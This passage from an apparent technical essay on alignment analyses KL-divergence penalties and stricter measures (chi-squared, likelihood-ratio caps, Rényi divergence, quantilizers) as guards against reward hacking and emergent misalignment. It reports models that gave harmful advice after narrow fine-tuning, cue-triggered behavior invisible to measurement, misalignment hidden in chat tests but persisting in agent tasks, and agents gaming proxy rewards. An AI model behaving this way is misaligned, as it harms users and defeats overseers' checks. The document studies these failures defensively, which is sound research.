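Training on a narrow task can also change a model's behavior on unrelated questions. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) describes how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to answer programming requests with code that contained hidden security flaws. The model then began to give harmful answers elsewhere, such as suggesting self-harm in reply to an everyday lifestyle question. Betley and colleagues, who discovered this effect, named it emergent misalignment.

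The effect depends on what the training examples imply as well as what they contain. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), the same insecure code had little effect when the examples presented it as educational. The size of the effect also varies greatly. In one test of nine open models, training on insecure code raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0.07% to only 0.68%, and asking for answers in a structured data format doubled the rate.

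Misalignment of this kind is broad but uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that they could partly predict which questions a fine-tuned model would answer badly from the model's internal activity on those questions before fine-tuning. They also found moderate to high overlap between how fine-tuning shifted the model's activity on training prompts and how it shifted activity on test questions. This suggests that the behavior spreads because a change the model learns for one kind of prompt partly carries over to others.

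If all the training prompts ask for code, lifestyle questions have zero weight in the reported average. These experiments show that behavior can change a lot on prompts outside the average. They don't show that the KL divergence on coding prompts was small, and it may well have been large after training on thousands of insecure programs.

### Penalties computed on the narrow data

A KL penalty on the training data might still help with other prompts, because the same weights produce all of a model's answers. Kaczér and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They fine-tuned it on four sets of subtly harmful examples, covering code and legal, medical and security advice, and added a penalty on KL divergence from the original model, computed only on those examples. They then measured the percentage of the model's answers that an automated judge rated misaligned, both on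 general questions and on new questions from the training domain.

| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, with penalty | Training domain, no penalty | Training domain, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The penalty removed 90% to 92% of the misalignment on general questions, although it covered none of them directly. This is partly because the model learned less from the harmful examples, but misalignment in the training domain fell by only 31% to 62%, so the penalty reduced the spread of misalignment more than it reduced what the model learned from those examples. Each figure comes from a single run, though a 32-billion-parameter model behaved similarly.

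The original model gave misaligned answers to general questions 0.08% of the time, so the penalized models were still about 5 to 28 times as likely to give such answers. Kaczér and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a little further training without the penalty made the misalignment spread again.

The penalty lowered accuracy when a harmless task required the model to depart from its usual behavior. In one test, the model had to simplify arithmetic expressions in which the operators had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three levels with swapped operators, while the model trained with the penalty scored 1% or less. But on questions in Faroese, a language in which the model had little ability, accuracy was 45% with the penalty and 42% without it. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, the penalty lowered accuracy from 91% to 88%.

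Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, tried penalties of different strengths while fine-tuning two models on ordinary mathematics and programming. They took 112 measurements of behavior across areas such as refusals, truthfulness, sycophancy and attitudes to being shut down. Without a penalty, the average measurement moved by 4.68 percentage points, and 32 measurements clearly shifted under a statistical test with a five-point margin. The strongest penalty reduced these to 2.29 points and 13 measurements. The weakest penalty hardly helped, with 33 clear shifts.

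The penalty reversed improvements as well as damage, because it pulls a model back toward its starting point. In a broader comparison of four models, about half of the changes from unpenalized fine-tuning were improvements.

These results are encouraging about ordinary training, but they don't guarantee small changes on prompts the penalty doesn't cover. A policy could match the base model exactly on every coding prompt and differ completely on all others, and a penalty computed on coding prompts would still be zero. Gradient descent doesn't seem to favor such policies when nothing in training rewards them, but the remaining misalignment shows that it can still change behavior on other prompts.

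Kaczér and colleagues got their best overall results by including other prompts in training. They mixed in 5% general, harmless examples, choosing those that were much more predictable to an aligned model than to misaligned ones. This removed an average of 94% of the misalignment on general questions without impairing learning in the training domain. However, these models gave more incoherent answers than the penalized ones.

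### Triggers and formats

Some models behave normally unless the prompt contains a particular cue. If the developer's prompts never contain the cue, the measured KL divergence can be exactly zero even though the cue triggers entirely new behavior. Collecting more prompts without the cue doesn't reveal that behavior.

The base model may already have such a cue-dependent behavior. If training does not change that behavior, the KL divergence is zero even on prompts that contain the cue. KL divergence measures change, so a tight limit on it tends to preserve the base model's hidden faults along with its good qualities.

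A cue can be an ordinary feature of the task that nobody planted. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a case in which further safety training on chat-style prompts made a misaligned model look fine in chat tests, but the misalignment persisted in tasks where the model acted as an agent. KL divergence measured on chat prompts would be poor evidence of how that model behaves with tools.

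Changing just the format of a question can greatly change how two training methods compare on KL divergence. Schwarzer and Niekum trained a small Qwen model to guard a password in two ways. On ordinary prompts, the KL divergence from the original model at the first generated token was over a hundred times smaller for one method than for the other. That token only opens the section where the model reasons before it replies. With reasoning switched off, the KL divergence at the first token of the actual reply differed by a factor of only about two.

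In their first runs on toxic prompts from real users, Schwarzer and Niekum applied the KL penalty at the token that opens the reasoning section, and the models' replies collapsed. In later runs they applied it at the first token of the reply, and the models still answered normally. They had also switched to a gentler training method by then, so the new position may not fully explain the improvement.

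### Choosing the prompts

The bounds apply to the prompts on which the developer measures the KL divergence, so the developer has to measure it on the prompts that the conclusion is about. A claim about typical use needs a fresh sample of deployment prompts, in the formats that users and tools produce, and a claim about old abilities needs prompts that require those abilities.

A claim about infant doses needs an average taken over infant-dose questions. A developer could collect or write 1,000 of these directly, whereas finding that many by sampling the training mix would take about ten million prompts. The average KL divergence on that set would be 20 nats instead of 0.002. Reporting each group of prompts separately prevents a large, unchanged group from diluting a small one that has changed. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports KL divergence this way for models trained to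 reason, with separate figures for harmless prompts, adversarial prompts and attempts to get around safety training.

Developers can also use such a set to choose training data. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) selects fine-tuning examples that it predicts will change a model little on reference prompts outside the target task, then measures the KL divergence on held-out prompts of that kind. Across five models, this KL was 31% to 60% lower than after training on all the data. Part of the reduction may come from training on less data, since the method kept only 15% of the examples. Among the selection methods tested, it had the lowest KL for only two of the five models.

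Measuring the divergence separately for each group of prompts works only for kinds of prompt that someone has thought of. A random sample of deployment prompts can turn up others, but a sample of 10,000 has about a 5% chance of missing a kind that makes up one prompt in 3,300. A model that receives ten million prompts a day would answer about 3,000 prompts of that kind daily.

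## Stricter measures of distance and what they guarantee

An output can become ten million times as likely and still add little to the KL divergence if it remains rare. Other measures give more weight to large probability ratios. With some of these, the developer can infer a small change in expected harm from a small distance, but keeping the distance small also restricts useful learning more.

### A cap on the likelihood ratio

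Suppose no response is more than k times as likely under the trained policy as under the base model. Then for any harm H that is never negative,

E_π[H] = Σ π(y)·H(y) ≤ k · Σ π₀(y)·H(y) = k · E_π₀[H].

Expected harm can rise at most k-fold, however heavy its tail. A cap of k = 10 would limit the expected loss per conversation in the earlier example of the million-dollar mistake to one dollar, up from ten cents. A KL divergence of 0.01 nats allowed it to reach about $1,200. The guarantee requires H to be non-negative, so for a trading agent it covers losses, not losses minus gains.

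A cap also protects good behavior that is already reliable. If the base model leaves out a safety warning in 1% of the responses that need one, a policy with k = 2 leaves it out in at most 2%.

The cap guarantees less for common behaviors. With k = 2, a behavior can go from half of the base model's responses to all of the trained policy's. No frequency can change by more than 1 − 1/k, so keeping every frequency within 5 percentage points requires a k of about 1.05. The cap also has to apply to the whole response, because if each token can be up to 1.01 times as likely, a 1,000-token response can be about 21,000 times as likely.

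### Quantilizers and best-of-n

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes a kind of agent that meets such a cap by design. A quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of what a trusted base distribution would do, rather than taking the highest-scoring action. Applied to a language model with q = 1%, this makes every response in the top 1% 100 times as likely and drops the rest, so expected harm can rise at most 100-fold.

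No other policy with the same cap has a higher average proxy reward, because the quantilizer already puts as much probability as the cap allows on the highest-scoring responses. The cap therefore also limits average proxy reward. For scores with the tail t^−3, the base model averages 1.5, and a quantilizer that samples from the top 1% of its responses averages about 7. This quantilizer has a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, but a KL limit of 4.6 nats alone would allow an arbitrarily high average.

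Kwa and colleagues' Theorems 5 and 6 cover a selection procedure similar to a quantilizer, except that it keeps responses above a fixed score instead of a fixed fraction of them. They suggest that it could model an agent that takes random acceptable actions. By Theorem 5, stricter selection eventually brings no benefit if errors are heavy-tailed and independent of utility. A quantilizer therefore limits the damage from a bad reward model but doesn't guarantee any improvement.

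Best-of-n sampling can make any response at most n times as likely as it is under the base model. It can return a response only if the base model writes it in at least one of n tries, and the probability of that is at most n times the probability of writing it in a single try. Best-of-16 can therefore raise expected harm to at most 16 times the base model's level. Mroueh mentions that developers also fine-tune models to match the responses that best-of-n selects, but those models are not guaranteed to stay under the same cap.

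### The chi-squared bound

A cap depends on the single largest ratio. Chi-squared divergence is a compromise, an average that gives large ratios much more weight than KL does. Write w for the likelihood ratio π(y)/π₀(y). Then

χ² = E_π₀[(w − 1)²] = E_π[w] − 1.

KL averages log w over the trained policy's responses, and χ² averages w itself.

Let S be any quantity with a finite variance under the base model, and m its average there. Since w averages 1 under the base model,

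E_π[S] − m = E_π₀[(w − 1)(S − m)] ≤ √( χ² · Var(S) ),

where the last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. A χ² of 0.01 therefore limits the change in any such average to a tenth of its standard deviation. The same argument applied to −S limits decreases. It needs no exponential moment, so it covers many heavy-tailed quantities that the square-root bound for KL does not.

The t^−3 scores have a variance of 0.75. The policies in the examples of Theorem 1 raised the average score by 15. Under the bound, an increase that large requires a χ² of at least 300, and the actual values are far higher.

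| Scores the policy favors | KL (nats) | χ² | Largest likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 0.15 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Above 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 100 million | 10 trillion |

As the favored responses get rarer, KL falls toward zero while χ² grows. A developer who logged χ² accurately would see that neither policy is a small change.

The χ² guarantee requires finite variance. Under the tail t^−1.5, scores have a finite mean but infinite variance, and the construction from Theorem 1 can also produce a large increase in the average with a small χ². For example, raising the probability of scores above 100 million to one in ten million increases the average by about 30, with a χ² of 0.01. A cap on the likelihood ratio still limits the increase, because it requires only a finite mean.

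For rare events, the χ² bound falls between the other two. The table shows how many times as common an event can become under each limit. I set the three limits so that each allows a behavior to rise from 50% to 57%.

| Frequency under the base model | KL of 0.01 nats | χ² of 0.02 | Ratio cap of 1.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 38 | 15 | 1.1 |
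| 1 in 1 million | 1,600 | 142 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 790,000 | 4,500 | 1.1 |

### Training with a chi-squared penalty

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) adds a χ² penalty to DPO, which trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The resulting method, χPO, replaces log w in DPO's objective with w + log w, which amounts to penalizing χ² and KL together.

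With a KL penalty alone, the optimal policy's likelihood ratio w grows exponentially with the score, but adding the second penalty makes w + ln w grow linearly, so large ratios grow only about linearly. In an earlier example, a one-in-a-million output outscored all others by 13.8β, and the KL-penalized optimum produced it half the time. With both penalties and the same β, the optimal policy would produce it about 12 times in a million.

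Huang and colleagues also show how this helps when the data don't cover every response. In their example, the base model gives a decent response half the time and a worthless one nearly all the rest. It very rarely gives an excellent response or a bad one. With 10,000 labeled pairs, each rare response has a probability of one in 20,000, so there is about a 14% chance that neither appears in the data. Training may then treat the bad response as the excellent one. If that happens and β = 0.01, the DPO model gives the bad response almost every time. By the same formulas, the χPO model gives it about 0.24% of the time and the decent response otherwise.

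A larger β would help DPO here. At β = 0.1, DPO gives the bad response only about 1.5% of the time. But Huang and colleagues describe a more complicated construction in which no value of β works well for DPO.

Their main theorem bounds how far the learned policy's true reward can fall below that of any other policy. With n labeled pairs and a suitable β, the gap is at most proportional to √(C/n), where C is 1 plus the χ² divergence of the other policy from the base model. If the other policy is the base model, C = 1, so with enough data the learned policy can't be much worse than the base model. For DPO, the corresponding guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy the network could represent.

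The theorem assumes that true rewards lie between 0 and some maximum R, that the network can represent the optimal policy, and that people's choices follow the standard Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds of preferring one response to another depend on the difference in their rewards. The constant factor in the bound contains e^(2R), which is about 22,000 for R = 5. Because rewards have a maximum, the result concerns ordinary errors from limited data more than heavy tails.

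The experiments used a 1-billion-parameter model that summarizes Reddit posts, with GPT-4o judging how often its summaries beat a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate (%) | DPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At the usual setting, in the first row, the two methods are within the margin of error. χPO degrades much less with weak penalties and long training, partly because the combined penalty is stronger than the KL penalty at the same β. The χPO models also stayed closer to the base model in KL, so a fairer test would compare the methods at equal KL. χPO doesn't eliminate overoptimization, since it still lost more than eight points between one pass and four at β = 0.05.

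### Rényi divergence

KL, χ² and the ratio cap all belong to one family. The Rényi divergence of order α is

D_α = (1/(α − 1)) · log E_π₀[w^α].

The Rényi divergence of order α becomes KL as α approaches 1. It equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2 and approaches the log of the largest likelihood ratio as α goes to infinity. It never decreases as α rises, so an upper bound on it at any order above 1 also bounds KL.

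Higher orders α require weaker assumptions about the tails of S. Hölder's inequality, which generalizes Cauchy–Schwarz, bounds the average of |S| whenever the moment of |S| of order α/(α − 1) is finite under the base model. This condition is a finite variance for α = 2 and only a finite moment of order 4/3 for α = 4. The t^−3 scores meet it for any α above 1.5.

Zhang and colleagues derive the policy that maximizes reward U within a limit on D_α. Unless the limit is loose enough to allow only top-scoring responses, the optimal policy weights each response by

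π₀(y|x) · max(U − t, 0)^(1/(α − 1)),

where t is a threshold that depends on the limit. At α = 2, a response 100 points above the threshold gets 100 times the extra weight of a response one point above it. At α = 4, it gets only 4.6 times as much. As α grows, the exponent approaches zero, every response above the threshold gets the same weight, and the policy becomes a quantilizer. Responses below the threshold disappear entirely, so this kind of limit can eliminate behavior that the base model used to show.

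Their guarantee for heavy-tailed rewards covers tails of the form e^(−(s/K)^θ), for any positive θ. If C measures the scale of the centered reward, then

gain ≤ C · ( 2^(1/θ) · [D_α + c]^(1/θ) + 2 ),

where c depends on α and θ. Under a tail like e^(−√s), for which θ = 1/2, the limit grows with the square of the Rényi divergence. So a policy can't obtain unlimited proxy reward at a fixed divergence, as it can with KL.

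The theorem doesn't cover power laws, because a tail such as t^−3 eventually falls more slowly than e^(−(t/K)^θ) for every positive θ. It also doesn't show that a small divergence means a small change. With α = 2 and θ = 1/2, its bound is at least 8.9C even when the divergence is zero. The χ² bound is much more informative for small changes because it goes to zero. The Rényi bound is more useful for large changes, where √χ² becomes very large but log(1 + χ²) stays moderate.

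In the experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards, Zhang and colleagues tried every whole-number order from 2 to 10. The gold score typically rose and then leveled off instead of collapsing. When the policy learned to exploit a reward model by producing nonsensical token sequences, the proxy and gold scores again rose together under orders 2 and 4 until the gold score leveled off. Order 4 reduced the extreme proxy scores more than order 2 did.

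These results favor Rényi penalties but don't isolate why they did better. A higher-order Rényi divergence is at least as large as KL for the same policy, so at the same β the penalty in the Rényi runs was both stronger and differently shaped.

### Limiting the states an agent visits

For an agent that acts over many steps, one must also choose which distributions to compare. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue that small changes in an agent's action probabilities can lead it into very different states. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that was slightly more likely to give less insulin at each decision took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

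Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for almost any penalty on the average divergence between action distributions, some environment lets a policy improve the penalized objective while true reward falls below the base policy's. A simpler case, adapted from one of their proofs, shows how small changes at each step can add up. At each step, an agent has a 1% chance of falling into a state it can never leave, and a new policy doubles this to 2%. The KL divergence at each decision is only about 0.004 nats, but if each later step counts 1% less than the one before, the share of time spent in that state rises from 50% to 66%.

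The proof depends on averaging the divergence per step. If we sum it over the episode instead, with the same weights, the KL in this example is about 0.13 nats, which is easy to detect. Measuring the total, as Cohen and colleagues recommend, therefore addresses part of the problem.

Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of states and actions it visits over time. They assume that proxy reward U and true utility V have a positive correlation r over the states and actions the base policy visits. With σ for standard deviations under the base policy and Δ for the change in an average, their theorem is

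ΔV/σ_V ≥ (1/r) · [ ΔU/σ_U − √( (1 − r²)·χ² ) ],

where χ² compares the two occupancy measures. The proof separates standardized proxy reward into a part that follows true utility and a remainder, whose variance under the base policy is 1 − r². By Cauchy–Schwarz, the remainder can rise by at most √((1 − r²)·χ²). Any further rise in the proxy must come from true utility.

If r = 0.9 and χ² = 0.25, the remainder can contribute at most 0.22 standard deviations, so a proxy gain of 0.4 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.2. The theorem does not guarantee any improvement for the bad policies from Theorem 1. With r = 0.9, the policy that favors t^−3 scores above 1,000 gains about 17 standard deviations of proxy reward, but the subtracted term is 138.

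Unlike Theorem 4 of Kwa and colleagues, this result doesn't require errors to be light-tailed or independent of utility, only finite variances and a known correlation. Measuring that correlation requires some access to true utility. In some environments the guarantee is useless because no policy makes the right side positive, even though better policies exist.

They tested the idea in five settings where optimizing the proxy alone did serious damage:

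- In traffic control, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short commutes. Autonomous cars learned to block highway on-ramps, which kept the highway itself fast.
- In pandemic control, the proxy left out the political cost of decisions about lockdowns.
- In glucose control, the proxy gave priority to saving money on insulin.
- In a small gridworld, a robot could stand in a sprinkler from which all the tomatoes appeared to be watered.
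- In chatbot training, a larger reward model served as the true reward for a smaller one.

The table gives median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions | χ², actions | KL, states and actions | χ², states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
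| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |

In glucose control, nearly all the improvement came from comparing states as well as actions. Replacing KL with χ² added little there, though it mattered more in the gridworld. The evidence for χ² is less consistent than the evidence for including states. When the penalty covered states alone, KL did better than χ² in traffic and pandemic control. For the chatbot, the difference between 16.81 and 16.94 is smaller than the variation between KL runs. The figures also use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer couldn't identify without measuring true reward.

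The chatbot has no separate figures for states because its own tokens determine its state after the prompt. The KL over states and actions therefore equals the usual sum over tokens. These two quantities differ once a model uses tools or converses over several turns.

Kwa and colleagues reply that KL has the same weakness when applied to states. Theorem 1 holds for any heavy-tailed distribution, including the distribution of rewards over the states a base policy visits. Spending slightly more time in extremely overrated states could then raise average reward without limit, with almost no increase in KL, if the environment lets the agent control its visits precisely enough. Comparing states fixes the problem of small changes that accumulate, but fixing the heavy-tail problem also requires χ² or a stricter measure.

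### Costs and remaining gaps

Strict limits restrict harmless changes along with harmful ones. If the base model uses British spelling in 1% of its responses and the developer wants it every time, some responses must become at least 100 times as likely. A ratio cap that allows this can at best guarantee that harmful responses become no more than 100 times as likely, even though spelling has nothing to do with harm. A cap also limits how much useful skills can improve. With a cap of 10, a model that solves a hard problem 1% of the time can reach at most 10%.

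In the developer's first run, at 10 nats per response, χ² is at least e^10 − 1, or about 22,000, so the χ² bound allows an average to move by 148 standard deviations. The chatbot and summarization results suggest that a penalty based on χ² may still improve training at such distances, but the bound is too loose to guarantee much.

Stricter measures are also harder to estimate, because they depend on the rare outputs that samples miss. For the policy that favored scores above 1,000,000, χ² is 100 million, and nearly all of it comes from one response in 100,000. A sample of 10,000 responses has a 90% chance of containing none of these, and the estimate would then be close to zero. No sample can establish the largest ratio over all possible responses. Occupancy measures add another difficulty, because nobody can directly compute the probability of reaching a given state. Laidlaw and colleagues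 train a second network to distinguish states visited by the two policies and infer the ratio from its output, which is least reliable for states the base policy rarely visits.

Every guarantee here is relative to the base model. If a developer tests the base model in a million conversations and finds no failures, its true failure rate could still be about three in a million. A cap of 10 then allows 30 in a million, or 300 failures a day for a service that gives ten million responses a day. No measure of distance can make the base model itself more trustworthy, but Cohen and colleagues proposed a pessimistic imitator to try to do so.

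Averaging over prompts is still a problem for χ², but a smaller one when the new behavior was rare in the base model. In the infant-dose example, the new answers add only 0.002 nats to the average KL but about 48,500 to the average χ². If the policy instead always gives an answer that the base model gave half the time, the change adds only 0.0001 to the average χ², and a developer would miss it. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem in their theory by limiting the divergence on each prompt separately, but their experiments penalize an average.

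None of the trained penalties controls what the model does on prompts that weren't in training. The limits from best-of-n and quantilizing still hold on those prompts, because both methods select among the base model's own responses each time someone asks. With best-of-16, for example, no response to any prompt is more than 16 times as likely as it is under the base model.
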